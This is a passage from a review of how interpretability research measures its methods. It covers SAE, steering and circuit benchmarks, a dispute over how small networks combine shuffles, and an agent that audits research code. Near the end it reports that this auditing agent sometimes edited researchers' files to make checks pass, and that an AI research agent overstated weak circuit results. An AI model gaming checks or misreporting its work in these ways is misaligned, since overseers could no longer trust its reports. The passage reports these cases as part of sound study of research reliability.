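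Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, give a more specific reason why the pressure to be original might produce new metrics. In most of machine learning, they say, a new method has to improve on an established benchmark, so researchers have to reuse the benchmark's metric even when their method is original. Interpretability has had no benchmark with that authority, and conferences can accept a paper for its novel method alone. Researchers then have to choose their own way to show that the method works.

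Such pressures can change a field even if everyone is honest. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which selection for publications spreads weaker research methods without any deliberate misconduct. To see how, suppose that half of all labs validate their metrics and publish two papers a year, while the other half skip this step and publish six. If new labs copy existing ones in proportion to how much they publish, 75 percent of the next generation will skip validation, and 90 percent of the one after that. (These numbers are invented, and real labs also lose credibility when their results fail.)

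### Testimony and data

People in neighbouring fields describe similar incentives. *From Papers to Progress* (2026) argues that conferences, employers and funders in software engineering reward novelty, and quotes a researcher as saying that "too much effort goes into chasing 'new'". In interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all three language-processing researchers said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best existing models, while researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. This fits Orgad and colleagues' point that reviewers can enforce a shared measure when a field has one. However, three people are a very small sample.

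The interpretability researchers who make these complaints aren't independent of one another. Fazl Barez co-wrote both Lan and colleagues' paper and Orgad and colleagues' paper, and Saphra, Wiegreffe and Mosbach also worked on the second. Both are position papers, which argue for a change, and neither compares how papers with new and reused metrics fare in peer review. Orgad and colleagues do report that 21.8 percent of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who complained that the work wasn't actionable enough. But that figure doesn't concern metrics, and reviewers for a workshop about practical usefulness may not be typical.

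Mosbach and colleagues ran the largest survey, with answers from 138 people in language processing. When asked what interpretability research lacked, 25 percent of those who answered the question mentioned a big picture or unified understanding. In 10 percent of the answers, respondents wrote that researchers don't agree on which methods are reliable, so it is unclear how to evaluate the work. These answers confirm that some researchers see a problem, but not that careers cause it. PhD students made up 41.3 percent of the respondents, and only five were full professors, who usually have more say in hiring.

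Mosbach and colleagues also found that other papers cite influential interpretability work most often as background, less often for its methods, and least often to compare results. This is consistent with a field where researchers seldom compare their results. But citations can't be used to measure the rate of reuse. These data also leave out papers presented only at machine-learning conferences and can miss influential posts on forums and company websites.

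Papers can attract many citations without proposing a new method. Of the 50 most-cited interpretability and analysis papers, 26 percent propose a new method, while analysis is a theme of 40 percent and evaluation is a main contribution of 32 percent. The evaluation category can include tests of models, such as data sets for detecting stereotypes, so the 32 percent figure doesn't show that interpretability metrics are popular.

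Some evidence also counts against a simple version of the credit argument. Researchers invent scores even when no conference reviewer is involved, as Anthropic's team did in its May update. Critics of existing metrics can succeed too, since Adebayo and colleagues published their attack on saliency maps at NeurIPS. But their paper, like many later critiques, introduced a new test. Pressure to be original might explain why critics add metrics even as they try to reduce the number, although exposing an unknown fault may simply require a new test.

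Official support for checking earlier results has grown but remains limited. NeurIPS now invites reproduction studies, including failed ones. Authors present these papers at the conference but publish them in a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, rather than in the NeurIPS proceedings. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine-learning conferences still have no robust process for correcting mistakes in accepted papers, and proposes a track for refutations and critiques.

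Researchers could test these incentives directly using reviews from the conference ICLR, which are public even for many rejected papers. They could label each interpretability submission by whether it introduces, changes or reuses a metric, then compare the reviewers' scores. They would have to account for new methods, which often accompany new metrics and might be what the reviewers are rewarding.

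### Choosing the examples

An author can also make a method look good by choosing which results to show. Stephen Casper criticised this cherry-picking in a 2023 series of posts on the Alignment Forum, and Lan and colleagues list it among the common pitfalls of mechanistic interpretability. Lan and colleagues define it as showing results only on favourable tasks or hand-picked examples, and advise researchers to use random samples or all the data and to report failures. If a paper shows only the five clearest of an SAE's 10,000 features, readers can't tell how many of the other 9,995 are clear.

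Authors can cherry-pick metrics in the same way. Suppose that a new method is no better than an old one, and that each of five metrics is equally likely to favour either. If the metrics are independent, the chance that at least one favours the new method is

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

Real metrics overlap, so the true chance would be lower. Still, a long list of accepted metrics gives authors more opportunities to find a flattering one, even if they invent none themselves. Reporting all five results would remove this advantage.

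### The case for looking before measuring

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Olah and Jermyn argued that qualitative results should be "first class citizens" in interpretability. Researchers in young sciences often observe things before they can measure them. Biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells. Interpretability researchers are still debating whether "features" are a sensible way to think about a model, so they may not yet know what to count.

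Any single number also hides most of the data behind it. Olah and Jermyn's example is Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that have the same means, standard deviations and correlations but look completely different when plotted. Anthropic's team had a similar problem when it tried a change to its dictionary-learning method, the technique behind SAEs. The summary statistics were promising, but when the researchers later looked at the features, they realised that the statistics were misleading.

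Olah and Jermyn are especially critical of papers that define a metric, claim that it represents some interesting property, and then measure it carefully. They call this "a kind of Cargo-Cult Science", because error bars can't show that the metric tracks the property. They suggest that researchers do it partly because numbers are defensible, since at worst the scientific community still treats results in a familiar format as science. Their account is also testimony, but it complements the credit argument. If reviewers expect a number and the field has no accepted metric, a new metric is an easy way to provide one.

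Olah and Jermyn's alternative to statistical significance is the "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise or an artefact of the measurement. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, it didn't matter how many dull specimens he had looked at first. Olah and Jermyn accept that researchers can easily fool themselves this way, and they warn that the structure in some saliency maps comes mostly from the image. Sparse autoencoders similarly find convincing features even in random networks, so a striking pattern may need the same random baseline as a metric. Even detailed patterns can be illusory, like the elaborate networks of canals that astronomers drew on Mars in the late nineteenth century.

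In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts wants the field to stay "creative, chaotic", with careful theory alongside wild experiments. But he would also like more concrete improvements to models, partly to win over sceptical colleagues.

Olah and Jermyn's argument is most convincing for claims that something exists. One well-checked example is enough to show that a model contains a feature for a particular concept, even if the researcher went looking for it. Casper's objection applies when researchers claim that a method usually works or beats another method. A hand-picked example can't support either claim, so researchers need a metric and a fair sample.

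## Is the field converging on shared benchmarks?

Shared benchmarks could remove much of the variation described so far if people used them. A reasonable test of convergence is whether independent groups use the same benchmark, unmodified, to compare rival methods. Explainable AI fails this test. Mechanistic interpretability comes closer, especially in work on steering (changing what a model says by altering its activations). But researchers there often modify the benchmarks they borrow and keep releasing new ones.

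### Three early attempts in explainable AI

ERASER (DeYoung et al., 2019) standardised both the data, a collection of human-marked texts, and the metrics. But it didn't specify which classifier to use, and a faithfulness score depends on the classifier as well as the explanation. Its metrics have lasted better than the benchmark as a whole. Papers from 2024 and 2025 still report one of them, comprehensiveness, but with different rules for which words to delete.

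Quantus, a toolkit that Anna Hedström and colleagues released in 2022, standardised the code for more than 30 metrics by offering them through a common interface. Users still pick the data, the model, the metrics and the settings, so two papers can both use Quantus and report scores that aren't comparable.

OpenXAI, which Chirag Agarwal and colleagues released the same year, was closer to a complete benchmark. It combined datasets, trained models, metrics and public leaderboards, mostly for tabular data such as credit records. Researchers who work on images or text can't use most of it.

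There seems to be no count of how many papers use Quantus or OpenXAI, but neither became a required comparison. Klein's team and Saifullah's team each assembled its own set of metrics for its large comparison. XAI researchers therefore share metrics and code, but not a fixed combination of data, models and settings on which outside groups regularly test rival methods.

### RAVEL: changing one fact at a time

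RAVEL, which Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a method can separate one fact about something from other facts about it. Suppose a researcher claims to have found the features that represent a city's country. The researcher copies their values from the model's run on a text about Tokyo into its run on a text about Paris. The model's output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. As in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, the score depends on both whether the intended change occurs and whether anything else changes.

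Mueller and colleagues included part of RAVEL in their own benchmark, MIB. Half of its test prompts concern the attribute that should change, and the rest concern something else. Copying the whole activation from Tokyo replaces all of Paris's attributes with Tokyo's, so it should pass about half of the tests. For the continent attribute in a Gemma 2 model, this method scored 48 percent on average across layers. Selected SAE features scored 64 percent, no better than the 66 percent for selected neurons (individual dimensions of the activation). Distributed alignment search (DAS) scored 75 percent, but it had the advantage of learning its directions from labelled examples of the attribute being tested.

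### SAEBench and its audit

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measures SAEs in eight ways, in response to the field's reliance on reconstruction scores. The metrics include reconstruction (as loss recovered), automated descriptions, RAVEL, unlearning, and probes that use only one or a few features. Another metric detects "absorption", where a feature for words starting with S, for example, fails to activate on some of them because more specific features activate instead.

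The last two metrics involve removing features. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as a dataset in which all the doctors are men, and tests whether removing the SAE's gender features makes the probe classify by profession instead. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing the features for one profession makes the probe for that profession less accurate without making the others worse.

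The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features at the same time, did best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity levels, although they reconstructed activations less well than some other designs. Enlarging the dictionary made most designs worse at separating concepts, but generally made Matryoshka SAEs better. Measuring reconstruction alone would have missed both of these advantages.

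Karvonen and colleagues don't combine SAEBench's eight metrics into one score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. They acknowledge that simpler methods without an SAE do better on several of the tasks, but they kept those tasks to cover a wide range of abilities, and describe some of them as diagnostic rather than practical. Keeping them is reasonable for comparing SAEs with one another, but a high rank on SAEBench doesn't show that anyone should use an SAE for those tasks.

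A year later, a member of the SAEBench team audited the suite. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six metrics, including a newer probing test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. He first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by at least

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4}\, s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

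before the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 features removed, $s$ was 0.021, so the difference must be at least 0.083. The average score was only 0.094, which means that one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another before a single run could separate them. For the newer probing test with five features, a difference of 0.008 was enough.

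Chanin then trained SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features. A perfect SAE, built from those known features, scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Scores on this metric correlated with how well an SAE had recovered the true features at +0.65 when the test removed 10 features, but at −0.31 when it removed 50. The original SAEBench paper mostly reported results for 20. When the test removed 500 features, real SAEs scored lower on both this metric and targeted probe perturbation as training went on.

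Chanin advises researchers to stop using both metrics. Matryoshka SAEs led on five metrics, including these two, so the evidence for that design is narrower than it looked in 2025. The design still leads on RAVEL, probing and absorption, though the audit didn't cover absorption.

The remaining metrics often miss small differences. Chanin compared four versions of the Matryoshka design, training each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 measurements distinguished the versions with confidence, and four of those seven were the reconstruction measures that SAEBench was meant to supplement.

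### AxBench: prompting wins

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of detecting and steering towards 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, using two layers of each. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features. For steering, a method has to work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

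$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 points scores 0, even though its ordinary average would be 1.33. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" regardless of the question.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
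| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best. Difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, beat SAEs at both tasks. A classifier that only counted words detected concepts almost as well as an SAE feature chosen with labelled examples. That may be partly because a language model wrote the test passages, and its word choices can reveal the concept.

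Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 along with their benchmark, but it didn't rank first on average at either task, so there is less reason to suspect that the benchmark favors it. It did steer much better than the other methods that alter activations.

### How SAE researchers replied

Wu and colleagues had partly blamed the descriptions of the SAE features, which tend to name particular words and miss more abstract meanings. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) added that the features were badly chosen. Most features either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, and only a few do both. This fits the AxBench table, where choosing features that detect a concept well greatly improved detection but not steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, filtering out features with little effect on the output gave SAEs the best steering score at one layer among methods that alter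 activations, and 90.7 percent of the best score at another layer.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) made a stronger claim in the full title of *Steering LLMs?*, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but the paper reports that SAEs came close to LoRA and did worse than prompting. The researchers matched SAE features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that also affected the output.

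AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether a method can steer towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead chose the concepts to match the SAE's best features, which doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards a concept that isn't among them. Their comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because they took its score from the original paper, which used the original concepts. Prompting did better on the new concepts, probably because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too.

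Their study still supports Wu and colleagues' suspicion about the descriptions. For 100 random features with the usual descriptions, they got results much like those in the original paper. Features with better labels scored much higher, including on the component that measures only whether the concept appears.

They also argue that prompting is an unfair comparison because developers train language models to follow instructions. This objection matters for measuring how well an SAE has captured a concept, but someone who only wants to control the model has no reason to ignore the method that works best.

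### MIB: circuits of many sizes

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests more kinds of method than the other three. It covers the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Researchers had studied the first two extensively but not the last two. Mueller and colleagues chose this mix so that a method couldn't do well by succeeding only on familiar tasks. The ordinary models range from GPT-2 to a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

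One track tests methods for finding circuits. Each method has to produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections upwards, and MIB calculates the recovery score of each. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used this score for two different purposes, so they defined two metrics:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

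Here $f(C_k)$ is the recovery score of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is high when the circuits do the task well, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is low when they behave like the full model. If one method's circuits had a recovery score of 1.5 at almost every size and another's had 1.0, the first method would have the better CPR (1.5 against 1.0) and the second would have the better CMD (0 against 0.5).

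Both formulas give most of the weight to large circuits and little to the small ones that people could most easily study. Circuits with more than half of the connections account for half of the score, and circuits with less than 1 percent account for about 1 percent of it. A method could recover nothing with any circuit of 1 percent or smaller and still get an excellent CMD, between 0.01 and 0.02.

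A version of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what patching each connection would do, did best on average. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. DAS did best on the second track, which tests methods for locating variables such as the position of the right answer and includes the RAVEL tests.

### Models with known circuits

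To supply the ground truth that ordinary models lack, Mueller and colleagues added a model based on InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024. InterpBench trains small models to follow a known algorithm in known places:

1. Write down an algorithm for the task as a series of steps.
2. Assign each step to a particular component of the model.
3. During training, copy that component's activations from one input to another, and require the output to change as it would if someone had changed that step of the algorithm.
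4. Do the same with components outside the circuit, and penalise any change in the output.

The finished model should perform the task using only the assigned components. Researchers can then score a method by its AUC for telling true connections from false ones. For the Mary and John task, the table compares some of MIB's results on such a model with results for the same methods on GPT-2.

| Method | Known circuit, AUC (high is good) | GPT-2, CMD (low is good) |
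|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 and worst on the known circuit, where it fell below the random baseline. Attribution patching with average activations did well on the known circuit and poorly on GPT-2. A method chosen for its success on the known circuit could therefore be a poor choice for GPT-2.

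Some of the reversal may come from the metrics, since one is based on connections and the other on behaviour. Mueller and colleagues also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. But there is good reason to expect ordinary models to differ from synthetic ones, because their training doesn't penalise components for interfering with one another or require each step to happen in one place. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists whether results transfer from synthetic models among the field's open concerns.

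### A competition with four teams

MIB has public leaderboards and a private set of test questions, so researchers have to submit their circuits to get an official score. To attract entries, the BlackboxNLP workshop held a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams submitted ten methods, which it calls a relatively small number.

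The teams represented only two independent groups from outside MIB, since one team included several of MIB's creators and two others had mostly the same members.

The five circuit methods in the results table have scores for only 21 of 55 possible combinations of method, model and task. The most complete entry came from the team that included MIB's creators, but even that team tested only some models and tasks because, it says in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), its method needed too much computation. None of the five methods has a score on the model with a known circuit, where a mistake would be easiest to identify.

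The entries improved on earlier results. One averaged the scores of several existing methods and raised the CPR for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 from 2.30 to 2.43. But a perfect copy of the full model would score 1, so this is an improvement only if the goal is a circuit that does the task more strongly than the model does. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric.

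In the other track, a new method raised the average score for finding where the Llama model represents a city's continent from 75 to 84 percent, and a more flexible version did about as well. The organisers warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't contain, much as powerful probes can memorise labels.

### What later papers kept and changed

Researchers can adopt a benchmark even if its leaderboard has no entries. Two papers from May 2026 evaluated new steering methods on AxBench much as its creators intended. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) follows the original evaluation procedure, including its three scores, and trains on a larger set of concepts that Wu and colleagues had released. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports scores for two of the original combinations of model and layer. Readers can therefore compare both methods with those in the original AxBench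 paper.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) also reports "results on AxBench", but uses only the benchmark's scoring. Its concepts are six kinds of learning goal, from remembering to creating, so its scores aren't comparable with anyone else's AxBench scores.

Papers that keep the 500 concepts can still tune the methods differently. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) each use their own tuning rule.

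| Study | Concepts | How it chooses the steering strength or training rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The original 500 | For each concept, using half of its ten instructions |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Stack Exchange tags | For each feature, by cross-validation on 20 instructions |
| Yang and colleagues | The original 500 | One strength per method for all concepts |
| *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* | The original 500 | For each concept, using the other 499 |

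These rules can change the result. In an invented example, one concept scores 1.5 with weak steering and 0.3 with strong steering, while another scores 0.2 and 1.2. Choosing the best strength for each concept gives an average of 1.35, but using the best single strength for both gives 0.85. A method that needs a different strength for each concept would therefore look much worse under the second rule. Prompting has no strength to choose, so it would score the same under both rules.

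Even a careful reader can get such details wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench uses one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept.

Papers on circuits use MIB in equally varied ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reuses it in the ordinary way, by running the circuit track and comparing its CMD scores with those in the original paper. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) keeps both metrics and some of the prompts, but adds a task and uses several models that aren't in MIB.

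*Query Circuits* (2025) turns CMD into a new metric by limiting the distance from the full model at each circuit size and reversing the scale so that higher scores are better. The new metric is easier to use for explaining the answer to a single prompt, but the leaderboard doesn't report it. Other researchers still use older tests. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, checks how well its method recovers circuits that earlier papers published for GPT-2, which assumes that those papers found the right components.

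Of the eleven later papers discussed here that use AxBench or MIB, five kept the main procedure and six changed the data, the tuning or the metric. These counts can't be used to estimate the field's reuse rate, because the eleven papers aren't a random sample and the counts leave out papers that use no shared benchmark.

SAEBench may be even more popular. Chanin calls it the "de-facto standard" for evaluating SAEs, but he helped build it and doesn't count its users. RAVEL has spread mainly as part of other benchmarks. SAEBench and MIB both include it, and two of RAVEL's creators also worked on MIB.

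### More benchmarks in 2026

Researchers have kept making new benchmarks since those of 2025. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to detect improvements in SAE design. Their alternative is the source of the artificial data Chanin used in his audit. They present it as a minimum requirement, since an SAE that can't find features in data built to contain them is unlikely to find them in a real model. It therefore adds to SAEBench's tests rather than replacing them.

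Yang and colleagues introduced SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics for steering. They argue that AxBench measures too few side effects, because it checks only whether steered answers are fluent and follow instructions. SteerScope also tests knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. The team compared 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on two Gemma models.

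Some newer steering methods had scored higher than prompting on existing benchmarks. On SteerScope, no method that alters activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. This supports AxBench's main conclusion while accounting for side effects, which AxBench largely left out. SteerScope also reuses AxBench's 500 concepts and sets the strength of each method using AxBench's overall score.

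The same paper cites four other steering benchmarks dated 2026: SteeringSafety, FaithSteer-BENCH, SteerEval and CLaS-Bench. They cover safety, reliability in use, different kinds of behaviour and 32 languages. Three benchmarks outside steering, Pando, RepBench and WorkspaceBench, also appeared in 2026. Including SynthSAEBench and SteerScope, there were at least nine new benchmarks that year. Most of them measure something that the older benchmarks don't, so they have mainly increased the number of benchmarks in use. But a new benchmark can reuse much of an old one, as SteerScope does.

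### How close mechanistic research comes

AxBench comes closest to being a shared benchmark. Several groups have used its concepts and scoring to compare rival methods, some with essentially no changes to the procedure. But this shared use is limited to steering, and mostly to two small models from one family. SAEBench can't be counted as shared until someone shows that outside groups use it unmodified, and its own audit gives those groups good reasons to drop two of its metrics.

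MIB has worked as a shared benchmark in a few cases. For example, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its new method with Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), whose developers seem to have tested it mostly on MIB, and reports that MAttr had the better CPR. The paper then shows that most of MAttr's lead comes from circuits with recovery scores above 1. The new method did better on CMD, and the two nearly tied on a metric the paper adds.

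## What does fragmentation cost safety research?

So far, the documented problems are mostly lost research time and explanations that nobody can confidently rank. Researchers also fear larger harms, such as a lab trusting a wrong explanation or ignoring a correct one, but there is much less evidence for these. None of the research discussed here links an unsafe release to interpretability scores that people couldn't compare.

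### Two explanations of one small network

The clearest documented case concerns networks that learn to combine shuffles. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and these shuffles form what mathematicians call a group. The network receives two shuffles and must name the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. It has a single hidden layer, and there are only 14,400 possible pairs, so researchers can test it on every input.

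Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. On their account, it turns each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices to get the one for the combined shuffle, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

Here $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ are the matrices for the two shuffles, $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$, and the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. In the simplest version, with 5 × 5 matrices of zeros and ones, the trace is the number of cards that end up where they started. If $c$ is the right answer, undoing it and then doing both shuffles leaves all five cards in place, so it scores 5. Any other candidate scores at most 3, since four cards can't be in place while the fifth isn't.

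Chughtai and colleagues presented four kinds of evidence. The output scores followed the formula, and two patterns it predicts accounted for 84.8 percent of their variation. The input and output weights closely matched entries from the relevant matrices. They could extract the product matrix from the hidden layer. Deleting the parts that are essential under this account ruined the network's performance, while deleting the rest did no harm.

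Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that each neuron performs a simpler test, such as whether the combined shuffle brings the fifth card to the top. In an example adapted from theirs, each shuffle adds a number to the neuron's input:

| Place | If the first shuffle moves the fifth card to this place | If the second shuffle moves the card in this place to the top |
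|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If the first shuffle moves the fifth card to place 2 and the second moves the card in place 2 to the top, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. The total is zero only when the two places match, which means the fifth card ends up on top. Tests for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing place are enough to identify the answer. Mathematicians use the term "cosets" for the sets of shuffles that such a neuron treats alike.

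Stander and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all the neurons of 228 networks, of which 128 had learned to combine shuffles of five cards and 100 had learned to combine shuffles of six. When they removed the neurons without the pattern from the five-card networks, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple record of whether each shuffle was odd or even.

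They also realised that the output scores couldn't settle the question. The trace in the card example equals the number of cards that the candidate and the right answer put in the same place. A network that counts matching placements would therefore produce the same scores as one that multiplies matrices.

### How a third team reconciled them

Stander and colleagues had also altered their networks in ways that should help or harm a network that uses cosets, and the results matched their predictions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add hours on a 53-hour clock. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so the coset account can't be true of these networks.

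| Change to the network | Accuracy, five-card shuffles | Accuracy, addition with 53 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace negative activations with positive ones instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that tends to raise activations | 88% | 49.80% |
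| Add noise that tends to lower activations | 98% | 83.17% |

The interventions had the same kinds of effect on both sets of networks. They could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that they didn't was weak evidence for it.

Wilson Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai's team hadn't explained how the hidden layer multiplies matrices, and the coset account was compatible with many possible weights, including some that would work badly. Wu's team found that the weights come from small sets of points that the shuffles rearrange among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. They proved that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when the weights fit both earlier descriptions.

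The new account also explained a puzzling result from the first paper, that networks learn one type of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another type of the same size. Wu and colleagues showed that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common type and 100 for the rare one.

To test the explanations, they used compact proofs, a method that one of them, Jason Gross, had helped to introduce earlier that year. A compact proof turns an explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

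1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the share of inputs for which the margin is larger than that limit.

If the margin for an input is 10 and the scores can differ by at most 6, the real network must get that input right. If they could differ by 12, the network may still be right, but the input can't be counted as correct in the proof. The calculation also has to be faster than running the network on every input, because a brute-force check requires no understanding of the network.

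Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card task. Running every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed a mean accuracy of 100 percent. Using their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average guaranteed accuracy of 50.4 percent. The guarantee was nearly 100 percent for about half the networks and 0 for most of the others. With the coset explanation, it was 0 percent for every network.

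A guarantee of 0 percent doesn't refute the coset account. Wu's team had to turn an informal explanation into a calculation, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. They also had more reason to look for a good proof for their own explanation than for a rival one. Their high guarantees are therefore stronger evidence than their guarantees of 0 percent.

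### What the dispute cost

Inconsistent methods, which Lan and colleagues blame for the conflict, are only part of the explanation. Stander and colleagues deliberately used the same task and architecture as Chughtai's team, and both teams ran deletion tests, which both explanations passed. Adopting deletion as the field's standard test would therefore not have settled the disagreement. The teams needed a test for which the two explanations predicted different results.

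The documented effect is lost time. The third paper appeared 20 months after the first, and Stander and colleagues write that it took "extensive effort" to work out why their conclusions differed from earlier ones. They had advantages that nobody has with a commercial language model, including a complete list of inputs and a branch of mathematics well suited to the task. Even after the third paper, Wu and colleagues claimed to understand only about half of their networks.

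The dispute didn't directly affect safety, since nobody relies on a network that combines shuffles. But if two explanations of a language model both passed the usual tests, safety researchers might not notice that either was incomplete.

### Running the code

Agreeing on a metric doesn't help if the code calculates it incorrectly. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. They tested it on 30 research outputs. AI agents produced 20 of them, half as attempts to replicate known results and half on open questions such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were human-written code repositories from published research.

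MechEvalAgent goes through a list of yes-or-no checks in three areas:

- Coherence: do the conclusions match the results, and does the code carry out the plan?
- Reproducibility: does the code run, and does a new agent that hasn't seen the report get results within 5 percent of the original?
- Generalisability: does the finding hold for at least one example on a new model and on new data, and does any new method work on a similar task?

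More than 90 percent of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 percent failed at least one coherence check. These figures make the research look worse than it probably was. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run. Suppose that each of ten checks has a 5 percent chance of failing by mistake in each run, independently of the others. The chance that a faultless output fails at least one is

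$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

Some failures also have little to do with whether the results are correct. One reproducibility check penalises duplicated code, and human reviewers agreed with the agent's verdict on it only 30 to 40 percent of the time. Another penalises code that produces an error, although the AI researchers often fixed these errors in the next piece of code.

The main results lacked adequate measures of uncertainty or statistical significance in 80 percent of the outputs (all 20 AI-generated ones and four of the ten human ones). The figure was the same when Bai and colleagues counted only failures that occurred in at least two of the three runs. One AI researcher wrote that its results strongly supported a circuit for the Mary and John task, although the circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance. One human-written repository lacked the code for two sets of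 experiments that the paper reported.

Scores can also be incomparable when the metric is the same. An AI researcher reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention, while MechEvalAgent used all of them.

Three members of the team also reviewed the outputs by hand, one reviewer per output, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, and its verdicts matched the reviewers' more than 80 percent of the time. Agreement averaged about 45 percent for versions of the agent that couldn't see or run the code. But in early tests the agent sometimes edited the researchers' files to justify a pass, so it needs supervision too.

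The study documents a reliability problem, but fragmentation explains little of it. A standard metric wouldn't supply missing code or make researchers report uncertainty. Ten human-written repositories are also too few to estimate how common these faults are in the field.

### Three scientific standards

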